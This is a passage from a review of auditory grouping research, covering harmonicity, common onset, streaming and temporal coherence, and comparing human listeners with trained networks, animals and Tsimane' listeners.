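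A mistuned partial does not leave the group all at once either. Listeners hear it as a separate tone at a mistuning of 1.3% to 2%, but it continues to shift the pitch of the whole complex until the mistuning reaches 3% or 4%. This is hard to explain with a harmonic sieve, a hypothetical mechanism that passes partials close to a multiple of the fundamental and rejects the rest. If the sieve made one all-or-none decision, a partial would stop affecting the pitch at the mistuning where it became a separate tone. Moore and colleagues suggest that a partial may instead be given gradually less weight as its mistuning increases. Roberts and Bregman (1991) considered the thresholds broadly consistent with a role for the sieve in grouping, but noted the same mismatch with pitch. With vowels the mistunings can be larger still. Darwin and Sandell (1994), in *Effect of coherent frequency modulation on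 grouping the harmonics of a vowel*, cite earlier work in which a partial mistuned by about 8% contributed less to the vowel people heard. Whether a partial counts as part of a sound therefore depends on whether the experimenter asks about separate tones, pitch or vowels.

People hear short tones as one sound more readily than long ones. When Moore and colleagues cut the duration from 1,610 to 50 milliseconds, thresholds for detecting a mistuned partial rose by a factor of three to five. They explain this as a competition between two cues. Partials that start and stop together tend to fuse, while mistuning tends to separate them. The start and stop make up most of a short tone, but the steady middle of a long tone gives listeners more time to hear the mistuning. In support, they cite a 1980 thesis by Elizabeth Cohen. Steady inharmonic partials sounded like several sources, but they fused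 into one when Cohen gave them all the same sharp start and gradual decay.

Recordings of brain activity fit these reports. In *Inharmonicity enhances brain signals of attentional capture and auditory stream segregation* (2025), inharmonic sounds evoked an unexpected response. The researchers interpreted it as a known response associated with separating simultaneous sounds into distinct objects.

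### Inharmonic speech

Popham, Boebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Inharmonic speech reveals the role of harmonicity in the cocktail party problem*, tried the same manipulation on recorded speech, because a steady buzz with one mistuned partial is much simpler than the sound of a crowded room. Their software separates a recording into the buzz of the vocal cords and the filtering by the throat and mouth. They rebuilt the buzz as a sum of partials, moved the partials to new frequencies, and reapplied the original filtering. The resulting inharmonic speech keeps the changing pattern of energy that distinguishes one word from another, but its partials no longer share a fundamental.

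Mistuning only the third partial of a voice by about 2% was enough to make listeners hear a faint whistle alongside the voice. The threshold was similar for tones. With tones, listeners sometimes reported a second sound even when every partial was in tune. They made this mistake less often with speech, perhaps because they had learned from a lifetime of hearing voices to expect speech to be harmonic.

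In the main experiments, Popham and colleagues shifted every partial by a random proportion of the fundamental, up to 50% in the most extreme condition. They kept neighbouring partials at least 30 Hz apart so that slow beats would not blur the words. They played pairs of words, spoken at the same time by two people of the same sex, and 29 listeners typed what they heard. Mixtures of inharmonic words were about 20% less intelligible than mixtures of normal ones. Intelligibility fell as the shifts increased to 30% of the fundamental, then levelled off. Single inharmonic words played in quiet were about as intelligible as normal ones.

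That last result suggests that the loss comes from difficulty grouping sounds rather than from general damage to the words. A further experiment tested this by masking single words with two kinds of noise. Inharmonic words were no harder to recognize than harmonic ones in steady noise with the same average spectrum as speech, but they were harder to recognize in a babble of 20 talkers. Steady noise hides parts of a word but is hard to mistake for part of a voice, whereas babble contains fragments of other voices that the listener has to keep separate from the word.

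Harmonicity also helps people follow one voice while another is speaking. Listeners heard two sentences at once, saw the first two words of one, and had to report its last two. When the speech was inharmonic, they reported fewer of the correct words and more words from the other sentence.

A loss of 20% is smaller than the experimenters had expected. The shifts were much larger than the mistuning that makes a single partial stand out, so they had thought listeners would hear two inharmonic voices as a mass of separate partials. A simulated whisper, in which noise replaces the buzz of the voice, did far more harm. Listeners caught one of the two words on only about one trial in five, even though the words were chosen to be equally clear in quiet. Both kinds of altered speech lack harmonicity, but inharmonic speech still has distinct partials with gaps between them, and those partials rise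 and fall in loudness together. Popham and colleagues suggest that either property could help to keep the voices apart, but their experiments don't show which one does.

### Collecting the target or cancelling the background

People identify two simultaneous vowels better when the vowels have different fundamental frequencies. In early work that Chalikia and Bregman (1993) review, the ability to identify both vowels improved by about 18%, and the benefit seemed to peak at a difference of two or three semitones (a semitone is a step of about 6% in frequency). The obvious explanation is that listeners group the partials that fit each fundamental.

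Harmonic cancellation is a different explanation, in which listeners use the harmonicity of the background to remove it and hear what remains as the target. For example, a steady voice with a fundamental of 100 Hz repeats every 10 milliseconds, so subtracting a copy of the mixture delayed by 10 milliseconds removes that voice. Much of a voice with another fundamental survives, though somewhat altered. This works even if the target isn't harmonic, as long as the background is.

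Experiments with pairs of vowels supported cancellation. According to *Pitch at the Cocktail Party* (2026), a review of research on pitch and selective attention, listeners recognised a target vowel better when the competing vowel was harmonic. But Steinmetzger and Rosen later made inharmonic backgrounds differently, by adding the same number of hertz to every partial. For example, adding 50 Hz to the partials of a 200 Hz tone gives 250, 450 and 650 Hz, which are still 200 Hz apart but no longer multiples of 200. Speech was equally intelligible against harmonic and inharmonic backgrounds of this kind. Steinmetzger and Rosen argue that the earlier harmonic backgrounds had regular gaps that let listeners glimpse the target, and that those backgrounds also fluctuated less in loudness.

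The experiments with inharmonic speech cannot settle the dispute, because Popham and colleagues always paired two harmonic words or two inharmonic ones. The 20% loss could have occurred because listeners no longer heard the target as one sound, because they could no longer cancel the background, or both. To separate these explanations in people or in a network, a researcher would need to make only one voice inharmonic at a time.

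### Starting together

The best-known test of common onset uses vowels, because a small change in the strength of one partial can turn one vowel into another. A formant is a resonance of the vocal tract that strengthens the partials near it. The vowel in "bit" has a lower first formant than the vowel in "bet". Darwin and Sutherland (1984), in *Grouping frequency components of vowels*, synthesised seven short vowels with a fundamental of 125 Hz. The first formant rose in equal steps from 375 to 500 Hz, so the vowels ranged from "bit"-like to "bet"-like. Listeners labelled each vowel many times, which located the boundary where their answers switched from one vowel to the other.

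Darwin and Sutherland then added a 500 Hz tone to every vowel, which tripled the amplitude of the vowel's fourth partial, also at 500 Hz. When the tone started and stopped with the vowel, it raised the apparent formant, so listeners switched to "bet" earlier in the series. When the tone started 32 milliseconds before the vowel, the boundary did not differ significantly from where it had been with no added tone. A tone that started 240 milliseconds early also lost its influence. The sound during the vowel was the same whether the added tone had started early or on time, but the six listeners heard different vowels because of what came just before.

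A simpler explanation would be adaptation. Nerve fibres respond less to a frequency that has been present for a while, so the response to 500 Hz might already have faded when the vowel began. In one test of this, Darwin and Sutherland started the tone with the vowel but let it continue after the vowel ended. Adaptation during that extra time could not have weakened the earlier response to the vowel, yet a tone that continued for 32 milliseconds lost part of its influence, and one that continued for 240 milliseconds lost so much that the boundary no longer differed significantly from the original.

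In the other test, Darwin and Sutherland added a 1,000 Hz tone that started with the early 500 Hz tone and stopped when the vowel began. If listeners grouped the added tone with the early part of the 500 Hz tone, they could hear the rest of the 500 Hz tone as part of the vowel. If adaptation caused the effect, the added tone should change nothing, because its frequency is too far from 500 Hz to affect the nerve fibres that respond to 500 Hz. With 12 new listeners, the boundary moved about a third of the way back towards its position when the 500 Hz tone and the vowel were simultaneous. Grouping therefore accounts for a substantial part of the effect, although adaptation may contribute to the rest.

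The same paper explains why common onset cannot be a strict rule. As a talker's formants move, they strengthen some partials and weaken others, so the partials of one voice become audible at different times. If people grouped only partials that started together, nearly all natural speech would be unintelligible. Starting together is also not enough. When Darwin and Sutherland made one partial much too strong in pilot experiments, they heard a vowel plus an extra tone, even though all the partials began at once.

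### Changing together

Common fate covers shared changes in frequency and in loudness, and the evidence for the two is very different. When a singer adds vibrato, all the partials of the voice rise and fall in frequency together, in the same proportion. Listeners could plausibly use this to pick out the voice. In early experiments by Stephen McAdams, listeners compared two tones with 16 partials each, one in which all the partials wavered together and one in which a single partial wavered independently. They reliably judged that the second tone contained more sources.

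In a later experiment, reported in *Segregation of concurrent sounds. I*, McAdams (1989) combined three sung vowels into two-second chords, with fundamentals of about 131, 175 and 233 Hz. Ten listeners used a slider to rate each vowel's prominence from 0 to 1. They rated a vowel with vibrato and small random fluctuations 0.08 higher on average than a steady one. The largest gain was for the "ah" vowel at the highest pitch, which rose from 0.56 to 0.77. Less expectedly, it made no difference whether the other vowels wavered in step with the vowel being rated, wavered independently or stayed steady.

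The average gain was small, even though audiences at McAdams's public lectures had almost unanimously reported that a hidden vowel emerged when it began to waver. McAdams thought the laboratory procedure might be partly responsible, since listeners could replay each chord as often as they liked and had to search for every vowel in turn. He also describes an experiment by Rasch that also compared a moving sound with a still one. Vibrato on one tone let listeners detect it against a steady tone at a level 17.5 decibels lower, a reduction in amplitude by a factor of about 7.5.

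Shared changes in loudness have clearer effects than shared changes in frequency. A tone hidden in a narrow band of noise with fluctuating loudness becomes easier to detect when a second band of noise is added at a distant frequency, provided that the two bands fluctuate in step. This effect is called comodulation masking release. A plausible explanation is that the second band lets listeners work out when the first is quiet, or what the noise would be like without the tone. Carlyon (1991), in *Discriminating between coherent and incoherent frequency modulation of complex tones*, notes that attempts to find an equivalent effect for frequency changes had produced little or no benefit.

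Carlyon suspected that listeners who seemed to notice incoherent frequency changes were really noticing mistuning. His basic tone had partials at 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 Hz, and the frequency of each rose and fell by 2.5% five times a second. In the incoherent version, the middle partial lagged behind the others, and at the largest delay it moved in the opposite direction. When the outer partials had risen to about 1,538 and 2,563 Hz, the middle one had fallen to 1,950 Hz. It needed to be at 2,050 Hz to stay in tune, so it was 100 Hz out, well above the threshold for hearing a mistuned partial.

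To remove this clue, Carlyon used partials at 1,600 and 2,300 Hz, which are not in a simple ratio to begin with. All three listeners, including Carlyon, had been nearly perfect with the three-partial harmonic tone at the largest delay, but with the inharmonic pair they did no better than guessing at any delay. They could easily hear each partial waver, but they could not distinguish two partials that moved together from two that always moved in opposite directions. The wavering was realistic, close in speed and size to the vibrato of real singers.

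Other experiments supported the same conclusion. Listeners nearly always detected a constant mistuning of the middle partial at least as well as they detected incoherent wavering that produced the same maximum mistuning. With longer sounds and slower wavering, some listeners could detect incoherence in the inharmonic pair, but Carlyon noticed that those partials briefly passed through a 2:3 ratio. He therefore added more partials, which should have helped or made no difference if listeners could compare directions of movement. Performance improved when the added partials fitted a harmonic series with the 2,300 Hz one, but got worse when they fitted no series.

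McAdams's early result with 16 partials may have the same explanation. Even his inharmonic tones were within 0.3% of being harmonic, so a partial that wavered independently could still become noticeably more mistuned. Gardner and Darwin found that making one partial waver independently did not remove it from a vowel, although a constant mistuning can. Carlyon tested only three listeners, and he allowed that people might be weakly sensitive to shared movement in a way his tones did not bring out. But none of the results described here need such a sensitivity to explain them, so shared frequency change is the weakest of the three cues once harmonicity is held constant. If a network separates voices that waver independently, it may also be relying on harmonicity.

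### When cues disagree

The cues in natural sounds usually agree, so experimenters have to make them conflict to find out which are stronger. Darwin and Sutherland's 500 Hz tone was exactly in tune with the vowel, which favours grouping, but it started earlier, which favours separation. The difference in starting time outweighed the tuning even when it was only 32 milliseconds.

A second conflict arises when one partial switches on and off while the rest of the tone continues. In an example on McDermott Lab's demonstration page, *Simultaneous grouping*, the third partial does this, and listeners hear it as a separate tone even though it stays in tune. The effect depends on which partial switches. Hartmann and Goupell found that people were worse at judging the pitch of the switched partial when its number was high, and on the demonstration page the twentieth partial is harder to hear than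 the third. One likely reason is that the inner ear's filters are wide at high frequencies, so several neighbouring partials reach the same nerve fibres.

These examples suggest that differences in timing generally override harmonicity, and a direct comparison supports this. Turgeon, Bregman and Roberts (2005) found that the fusion of sounds depended mainly on how far apart they started and how much they overlapped in time. Harmonic relations had some influence, and differences in location mattered only when the sounds went to opposite ears. But timing does not always override harmonicity. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, all the partials started and stopped together, yet mistuning one of them by 1% to 3% was enough to separate it if the tone was long. A description of a conflict between cues therefore has to give the size of each, such as the timing difference in milliseconds and the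 mistuning in per cent, and a network should be compared with people at several settings of both.

### Grouping over time

Besides grouping simultaneous partials, listeners connect successive sounds into streams, as when they follow one melody among several. The standard stimulus, which Leon van Noorden studied in the 1970s, is a repeating pattern of two tones, A and B, in the order A, B, A, silence. When the tones are close in frequency or the pattern is slow, people hear a single stream with a galloping rhythm. When the tones are far apart in frequency and the pattern is fast, the gallop disappears and people hear two streams, each with an even beat, with the A tones repeating twice as fast as the B tones.

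At separations and speeds between these cases, listeners can hear either one stream or two. *Auditory scene analysis in music*, a review by Siedenburg, Hake and colleagues (2026), describes this as a region of ambiguity in which listeners may switch from one stream to two and back. The signal does not change when they switch. A network that gives one fixed answer for such a sequence could match the average listener but would miss this switching.

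The split into two streams also takes time to develop. Billig and Carlyon (2015), in *Automaticity and Primacy of Auditory Streaming*, found that people reported two streams more often later in a sequence and when the tones were further apart in frequency. Under the same conditions, people found it harder to detect an occasional irregularity in the rhythm. The detection task is useful because it does not require people to describe what they hear. Like Bregman's loop of six tones, it relies on people's difficulty in judging timing between streams.

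Billig and Carlyon also gave listeners another task during the first part of the sequence. As a result, fewer heard two streams when they turned to the tones. However, reports of two streams then increased faster than at the start of a sequence that listeners attended to from the beginning, so some of the grouping must have happened without attention.

Musicians use these effects deliberately, and their music shows that streams need not correspond to physical sources. Siedenburg and colleagues note that listeners hear three streams from a single cello when Pablo Casals plays a Bach suite. In a recording by Miles Davis's group, a trumpet and two saxophones blend into what sounds like one instrument.

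### Temporal coherence as a single principle

The leading proposal for a single principle that could replace this list of cues is temporal coherence, the idea that listeners group whatever rises and falls together. Shamma, Elhilali and Micheyl (2011), in *Temporal coherence and attention in auditory scene analysis*, developed it in response to the theory that people hear two streams whenever two sounds excite well-separated groups of neurons. That theory works for van Noorden's tones, since tones that are far apart in frequency excite different neurons, but it can't explain why listeners hear two simultaneous tone sequences as one stream even if they are an octave or more apart.

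In the proposal, the hearing system first breaks sound into channels, each of which responds to one feature, such as a frequency, a pitch or a location. It then computes how strongly each pair of channels is correlated over a window of 50 to 500 milliseconds. If 1 means a tone is present and 0 means silence, simultaneous tones might give the patterns 1010 and 1010, with a correlation of +1, and listeners hear one stream. Alternating tones give 1010 and 0101, with a correlation of −1, and listeners hear two. If the alternating tones are close in frequency, both excite the same channels, so those channels are active together and the tones stay in one stream.

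The same calculation could connect different features of one source. A singer's pitch, tone colour and position are all audible only while the singer is singing, and a second singer will rarely pause at exactly the same times.

*Segregation of complex acoustic scenes based on temporal coherence* (Teki, Chait and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with sounds made of 40 successive chords. Each chord lasted 50 milliseconds and was a random set of pure tones. In some sounds, several frequencies stayed the same for a few successive chords. These repeated tones were the "figure", and the rest were the background. The figure used different frequencies on every trial and covered the same range as the background, so no single frequency or chord revealed it. Listeners could find it only by noticing that several separate frequencies were repeating together.

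Listeners detected 93% of the most obvious figures without much practice, even though the longest figures lasted only 350 milliseconds. They detected 92% when the chords were half as long, and 83% when the figure's repeated tones rose by five twenty-fourths of an octave with every chord instead of staying at the same frequencies. Theories based on one frequency region at a time don't explain why performance improved as more frequencies repeated. A computer model that calculated correlations between frequency channels showed the same pattern of successes and failures.

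Detecting a change is easier than hearing a separate sound, as it was with mistuned partials. Teki and colleagues therefore also played three sounds with different backgrounds, two of which contained the same figure, and asked listeners which was the odd one out. Listeners did not do significantly better than chance when the figures lasted 200 milliseconds, but they did well at 400 milliseconds and were close to perfect at 600. With the longer figures, they had grouped the repeating tones well enough to recognise them against a new background.

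Temporal coherence explains grouping by common onset and by shared changes in loudness, because both make channels active at the same time, but it does not explain grouping by harmonicity. In Moore and colleagues' tones, the mistuned partial started and stopped with all the others, so its activity was highly correlated with theirs, but listeners still heard it as separate. Shamma and colleagues deal with this by extracting harmonicity and pitch before computing the correlations.

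Their account of attention is also doubtful. They propose that the correlations may be automatic but that listeners must attend to one feature of a source before its other features join it in a stream. This would explain why two streams take time to build up. However, Billig and Carlyon found that some of this build-up happened while listeners were busy with another task, which suggests that attention strengthens streaming but isn't strictly necessary for it.

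### Sine-wave speech and learned grouping

Speech poses a more basic problem for generic grouping cues. The word "stop" consists of a hiss, a silence, a click, a buzz and another silence. The hiss has no fundamental, and the parts start at different times and do not change together. By the cues described so far, listeners should hear them as separate sounds. Remez and Thomas (2012) argue in *Early recognition of speech* that these cues came from experiments on artificial patterns and do badly at explaining how people group the parts of real speech.

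Their main evidence is sine-wave speech. To make it, researchers replace each main resonance of a voice with a pure tone that follows its changes in frequency and strength. The result is a few whistles gliding up and down. Their frequencies are not multiples of a common fundamental, and each follows its own path, but listeners can still understand the sentence. People also understand speech after researchers replace its fine structure with noise, or even with the sound of a group of musical instruments. These sounds share their pattern of change over time with speech.

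Remez and Thomas also describe experiments that added a distracting tone. The tone interfered most when its frequency varied as a vocal resonance does, even though it carried no intelligible words. A tone that varied naturally in loudness but not in frequency was a poor distractor. They conclude that shared changes in loudness at the pace of syllables do little to make listeners hear the components of speech as one sound. This is evidence that temporal coherence doesn't fully explain grouping, at least for speech.

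Bregman distinguished primitive grouping, which depends only on properties of the signal, such as harmonicity and onset, from schema-based grouping, which uses knowledge of particular kinds of sound. A listener who knows a tune, a language or a friend's voice can pick out parts of a mixture that fit it. Billig, Davis and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Lexical Influences on Auditory Streaming*, using syllables that began with an "s" sound. After hearing the same syllable several times in a row, people began to hear the "s" as a separate stream, and then switched back and forth between hearing one stream and two. So with enough repetition, speech can split as primitive cues predict. The splitting also differed between real words and acoustically matched nonsense words, which shows that knowing a word influences it.

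The line between primitive and learned grouping is not always clear. Remez and Thomas do not think that people learn to group the tones in sine-wave speech, although it looks like a clear case of schema-based grouping. They cite experiments in which 14-week-old infants combined separated parts of a consonant before they were sensitive to the sound categories of their native language. They also think that this grouping requires attention, whereas primitive grouping is supposed to be automatic. It is not yet known whether this grouping is specific to speech or would work for any source that changes shape as it makes sound.

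The objection is strongest for one voice heard alone. With no competing sounds, people can understand speech without harmonicity, as they did with Popham and colleagues' inharmonic words in quiet. Grouping cues matter more when voices compete. Popham and colleagues point out that inharmonic speech remains largely intelligible in a mixture and sine-wave speech does not, perhaps because inharmonic speech keeps other grouping cues. Knowledge of speech and generic cues probably work together, and the balance depends on how much competition there is. *Listening with generative models* (Cusimano, Hewitt and McDermott, 2024) similarly cautions that models built from grouping cues fall far short of explaining how people hear real sounds in general, partly because the same local feature can mean different things in different surroundings.

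A network trained to recognise words might likewise rely on what it has learned about speech, so tests of the generic cues need mixtures, or sounds such as isolated tones where knowledge of words doesn't help. The table lists the main human results that such tests can use.

| Cue | Test | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonicity in tones | Moore and colleagues mistuned one partial | Listeners heard it as a separate tone at 1–3% mistuning |
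| Harmonicity in speech | Popham and colleagues played two inharmonic words at once | About 20% less intelligible than two harmonic words |
| Common onset | Darwin and Sutherland started an added tone 32 ms before a vowel | The tone no longer shifted the vowel boundary significantly |
| Common fate (frequency) | Carlyon made one partial waver against the rest | Nearly perfect detection in a harmonic tone, chance in an inharmonic pair |
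| Coherence across frequencies | Teki and colleagues repeated several tones among random chords | 93% of the most obvious figures detected |

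## Do the cues reflect the world or the human ear?

Vocal cords and strings produce partials at multiples of one frequency, whoever is listening. If people group partials by harmonicity because so many sources vibrate this way, a bird that hears the same sources, or a network trained on them, should come to use it too. But people might use harmonicity because of how the human cochlea divides up frequencies, or because they grew up with choirs and pianos. Other learners would then have no reason to share it. The same question arises for common onset and for shared changes in loudness. Experiments on Western adults can't separate these explanations, because the subjects have a human ear, a Western upbringing and a lifetime of hearing natural sounds.

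### Which features of sound occur together

If cues come from the world, they should show up in recordings without any listener. Młynarski and McDermott (2017), in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, built a statistical model to look for features of sound that occur together. Its first stage represented a cochleagram as a sum of short, learned patterns of energy over time and frequency. A penalty on activity kept most patterns switched off most of the time. The activity of different patterns was uncorrelated for white noise but strongly correlated for an owl's call, a hammer blow and a passage of speech, and the correlations differed between these three sounds.

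The second stage learned these combinations. It represented how strongly each pattern tended to be active rather than its exact activity, because even two utterances of "one" by the same speaker differ in detail. After training on speech and environmental sounds, some second-stage units represented sets of patterns that often occur together, and others responded in opposite ways to two dissimilar sets. The recordings weren't labeled with the number of sources or which parts came from which source, so co-occurrence alone was enough to produce simple groupings. Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence also relies on co-occurrence.

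A model may group sounds in ways that people do not. Młynarski and McDermott linked the model's groupings to people's in a later study (2019). According to King and Walker, the study showed that grouping depends not only on harmonicity, common onset and the other well-known cues, but also on previously unexplored features that commonly occur together in natural sounds such as speech and music. Siedenburg and colleagues take this kind of work to suggest that grouping principles are rules of thumb drawn from regularities in the acoustic environment.

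The unfamiliar cues are stronger evidence than the familiar ones. Psychologists already knew that people use harmonicity and common onset, so a theory that yields those two might have been made to fit. That would less easily explain why people also use cues that nobody had thought to test. But the result also complicates the natural abstraction hypothesis, which works best if there are a few distinct features. King and Walker conclude that the features people use are more numerous and varied than researchers had appreciated. If there turned out to be many overlapping features, two learners could use different ones and do about equally well.

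King and Walker also describe evidence that listeners can hear a source separately from the reverberation of the room around it, but do this less well when the reverberation falls outside the range that researchers measured in real places, both rural and inner-city. The listeners' ears are the same in both cases, so the anatomy of the ear can't explain the difference by itself.

### A network that learned grouping cues from recordings

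In *A Gestalt inference model for auditory scene segregation*, Chakrabarty and Elhilali (2019) trained a network on natural sounds and then gave it the tests that psychologists give to people. The training set contained about 4 hours of speech and 68 hours of BBC sound effects, including street, vehicle and animal sounds. A simulated cochlea with 128 filters, covering 180 to 4,000 Hz, turned each recording into a cochleagram.

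The first learned stage is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a layer of on-off units. It has 400 units, takes in 30 milliseconds of sound at a time, and is trained with a penalty that keeps most of the units off. The second learned stage consists of several similar networks that also take in the recent past, from 30 milliseconds in one network to 600 in another. Both stages were trained only to model the recordings. The third stage applies the principle of temporal coherence, strengthening connections between units that are active together and weakening connections between units that are not. It isn't trained on recordings.

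Chakrabarty and Elhilali then sorted the first-stage units by what they responded to. One cluster responded to sudden onsets, but no units specialised in endings. People also seem to give beginnings more weight. In Darwin and Sutherland's experiment, a tone influenced a vowel less when it started before the vowel than when it ended after the vowel by the same amount.

Another cluster of units responded to bands of energy spaced at one or two per octave, which Chakrabarty and Elhilali identify with harmonic partials. That spacing fits only the lowest partials of a note. The partials of a 200 Hz note are 200 Hz apart, so the octave from 200 to 400 Hz spans one step between partials, the next octave spans two, and the one after that spans four. The tuning of these units therefore doesn't prove that the network can tell a harmonic tone from a slightly mistuned one.

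A listening test gives better evidence. A 1,000 Hz target tone sounds eight times, accompanied by other partials, and the listener must judge whether the last target has changed by 4%. People find this hard when the target is in tune with the other partials and starts with them, because it fuses with them. They do better if the target is mistuned by 4% or if the other partials start 40 milliseconds before it. The network showed the same pattern. Like people, it also separated alternating tones that were far apart in frequency, kept simultaneous ones together, and took several seconds to split some sequences.

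To find out which units were responsible, Chakrabarty and Elhilali removed one cluster at a time and retrained the second stage. Without the harmonicity units, the network became much worse at separating the mistuned target and at identifying spoken colours and numbers in noise, but it handled sequences of two tones as before. Without the onset units, it did worse when the other partials started early but better at separating the mistuned target, presumably because the common onset no longer bound the target to the rest. Moore and colleagues had proposed that these cues compete in the same way in people.

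These experiments show that a learner can pick up harmonicity and common onset without human labels or a human task. They don't show that grouping as a whole emerges from sound. When Chakrabarty and Elhilali removed the coherence stage, the network could not separate the target from the other partials under any condition, even though its harmonicity units were intact. The network learned its features in training, but its designers provided the rule for binding them together. They also provided the simulated cochlea and chose how large a difference in the network's output should count as two streams, although other reasonable choices gave similar results. Speech made up only about one hour in 18 of the training data. Training a version only on wind, water and traffic would show how much the harmonicity units depend on exposure to voices, human or animal.

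### Birds, fish, frogs and other mammals

An animal can't report how many streams it hears, so researchers infer this from its behaviour. *Pitch at the Cocktail Party* describes two methods. In one, the animal first learns to tell a galloping rhythm from an even one, both played on a single tone. The experimenter then plays van Noorden's pattern of two tones, which sounds like a gallop to people only when they hear one stream. The responses of songbirds, and even of goldfish, depend on how far apart the tones are. In the other method, the animal has to follow one sequence of tones while ignoring a second. Macaques and ferrets, like people, do better when the sequences are further apart in frequency.

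Streaming also takes time to develop in monkeys. *The Contribution of Primary Auditory Cortex to Auditory Categorization in Behaving Monkeys* describes work in which monkeys judged whether the difference between two tones was small or large. The longer they listened, the more likely they were to answer "large", much as people become more likely to report two streams.

Frogs are a more demanding comparison because they have no auditory cortex and their inner ear uses two separate organs for different frequency ranges. Female gray treefrogs have to find a male of their own species in a chorus of several species, and they prefer calls with about 45 pulses a second. Nityananda and Bee (2011), in *Finding Your Mate at a Cocktail Party*, played 40 females such a call together with a continuous train of pulses at the same rate, timed to fall in the gaps between the call's pulses. A frog that heard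 the two as one sound would hear 91 pulses a second, which females find unattractive.

When the call and the other pulses had the same frequency or were three semitones apart, the females responded slowly or not at all. They responded significantly faster at six semitones, and the improvement levelled off at an octave. Nityananda and Bee ruled out the possibility that the frogs couldn't hear some of the distracting pulses, because pulses that interfered with a low-pitched call left a high-pitched one easy to find, and vice versa.

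Such results show that streaming does not require speech, music or a human brain. They are weaker evidence about the cues people use to group partials, because any ear that sorts sound by frequency will tend to separate tones that are far apart in frequency. In the frogs' octave condition, the two sounds were at 1.3 and 2.6 kHz, which mainly excite different organs of the frog's ear. *Pitch at the Cocktail Party* notes that streaming studies in animals have mostly used pure tones, so they have not tested whether animals use a difference in fundamental frequency to separate sounds that cover the same frequencies.

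Several species can detect a mistuned partial in a harmonic tone, which is some direct evidence about harmonicity. King and Walker report that ferrets are worse at this after damage to the connections from the auditory cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. They also report that the auditory cortex of macaques, like that of people, responds more strongly to a tone when one partial is mistuned. However, people can detect mistuning that is much too slight to make them hear a second sound, so animals may also be responding to roughness rather than to an extra source.

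Geissler and Ehret tested common onset by changing when individual partials started in a mouse pup's call. Nursing mothers were less likely to respond to the altered calls. The mothers may have had trouble separating the calls from background noise, or they may not have recognised them.

Species differ in how they extract pitch. The human cochlea separates only about the first five to eight partials of a harmonic sound. Nerve fibres that receive several higher partials respond to their sum, which repeats at the fundamental frequency. Other mammals often have coarser cochlear filters and rely more on this repetition. *Pitch at the Cocktail Party* suggests that ferrets and rodents, unlike people, might therefore separate sounds more effectively by their overlapping partials, but researchers have not yet tested this in behaviour. The separated partials and the repetition both give the same fundamental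 frequency, but a ferret and a person could still hear an artificial sound differently if it disrupted only one of these cues.

### What infants could show

Adults of any species have had time to learn, so infants provide a different test. Remez and Thomas cite experiments in which 14-week-olds grouped the parts of a consonant before they knew the sound categories of their native language, so the grouping can't have depended on learning those categories. The infants could still have learned to group sounds in some other way, because they had already spent months among voices, and hearing begins before birth. The experiments also used speech, so they don't show whether infants group other sounds by harmonicity or common onset.

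If newborns did use both cues, people probably don't learn them from music or conversation, but the cues could still come from the world. Cusimano and colleagues point out that evolution and individual development are both in effect ways of learning from data, over very different periods. A newborn might inherit a preference for harmonic sounds because its ancestors lived among animals with vocal cords, or because of some accident in the design of the cochlea.

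Experience changes how well a brain separates sounds. King and Walker describe rats that grew up in noise with particular statistical properties. The rats later performed better in listening tests, and their auditory cortex encoded calls more accurately. People can learn a new regularity within a single experiment, without trying to, and then use it to separate sounds. Adults might therefore have learned some of their grouping cues from their culture's music.

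### Two notes heard as one

*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (McPherson, Dolan et al., 2020) tested this possibility with the Tsimane', an Amazonian people in Bolivia. The participants lived in villages without electricity, had little exposure to Western music, and came from a culture with no tradition of performing music in groups. They therefore had little experience of simultaneous notes. The comparison group were non-musicians from the Boston area.

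Listeners who group sounds by harmonicity should sometimes mistake two notes for one, and the experiment used this mistake. It may happen when the notes' fundamentals form a simple ratio, because their partials then fit closely into a single harmonic series. The table gives examples with a lower note of 200 Hz. Its last column shows how many multiples of the shared fundamental, up to 1,200 Hz, are present in at least one of the two notes.

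| Interval | Size in semitones | Fundamentals of the notes | Shared fundamental | Multiples supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major second | 2 | 200 and 225 Hz | 25 Hz | 11 of 48 |
| Fourth | 5 | 200 and 266.7 Hz | 66.7 Hz | 9 of 18 |
| Fifth | 7 | 200 and 300 Hz | 100 Hz | 8 of 12 |
| Major seventh | 11 | 200 and 375 Hz | 25 Hz | 9 of 48 |
| Octave | 12 | 200 and 400 Hz | 200 Hz | 6 of 6 |

The fit does not get steadily better or worse as the notes move apart. McPherson and colleagues chose intervals with this property because people with no experience of harmony might simply hear close notes as one sound and distant notes as two.

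Both groups reported a single sound more often for intervals with simple ratios, which Westerners call consonant, than for dissonant ones. With synthetic notes, the difference was about twice as large in Boston (1.41 standard deviations) as among the Tsimane' (0.69). With sung notes, it was larger among the Tsimane' (0.47) than in Boston (0.20). The octave, fifth and fourth each fused more than the dissonant intervals closest to them in size, according to the summary in *Culture influences conscious appraisal*. In a separate test with sung vowels, both groups were better at telling one voice from two when the vowels were harmonic than when they were inharmonic.

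The groups differed in other ways. The Tsimane' were more likely overall to mistake two notes for one, and in an earlier study they were less sensitive than Westerners to mistuned partials. They also showed no detectable preference for consonant intervals, while the Boston listeners clearly found these more pleasant. The Tsimane' understood the rating task, since they preferred laughs to gasps and smooth tones to rough ones. So two cultures can share a way of grouping notes even if only one of them prefers consonant intervals.

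The Tsimane' result is good evidence that exposure to Western harmony doesn't create fusion. It can't show whether fusion reflects the world or the human ear, because Tsimane' and Western listeners both have human cochleas. It also can't rule out learning, because the Tsimane' hear human voices every day, and voices are harmonic.

### Shared ears, shared surroundings and sources that aren't harmonic

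People, ferrets and frogs are related, so their agreement may not show that several learners converged independently. Nityananda and Bee suggest that the frogs' ability may involve ancient hearing mechanisms that people and other vertebrates share. *Neuronal Correlates of Auditory Streaming in Monkey Auditory Cortex* also infers shared neural mechanisms from similar behaviour across species. If these animals inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor, they count as one example of a learner finding the cue, however many species researchers test. Even distant relatives can have similar hearing. *Stream Segregation in the Perception of Sinusoidally Amplitude-Modulated Tones* notes that starlings and people resolve time and frequency about equally well. Insects would make a stronger test, because their ears evolved separately from those of vertebrates.

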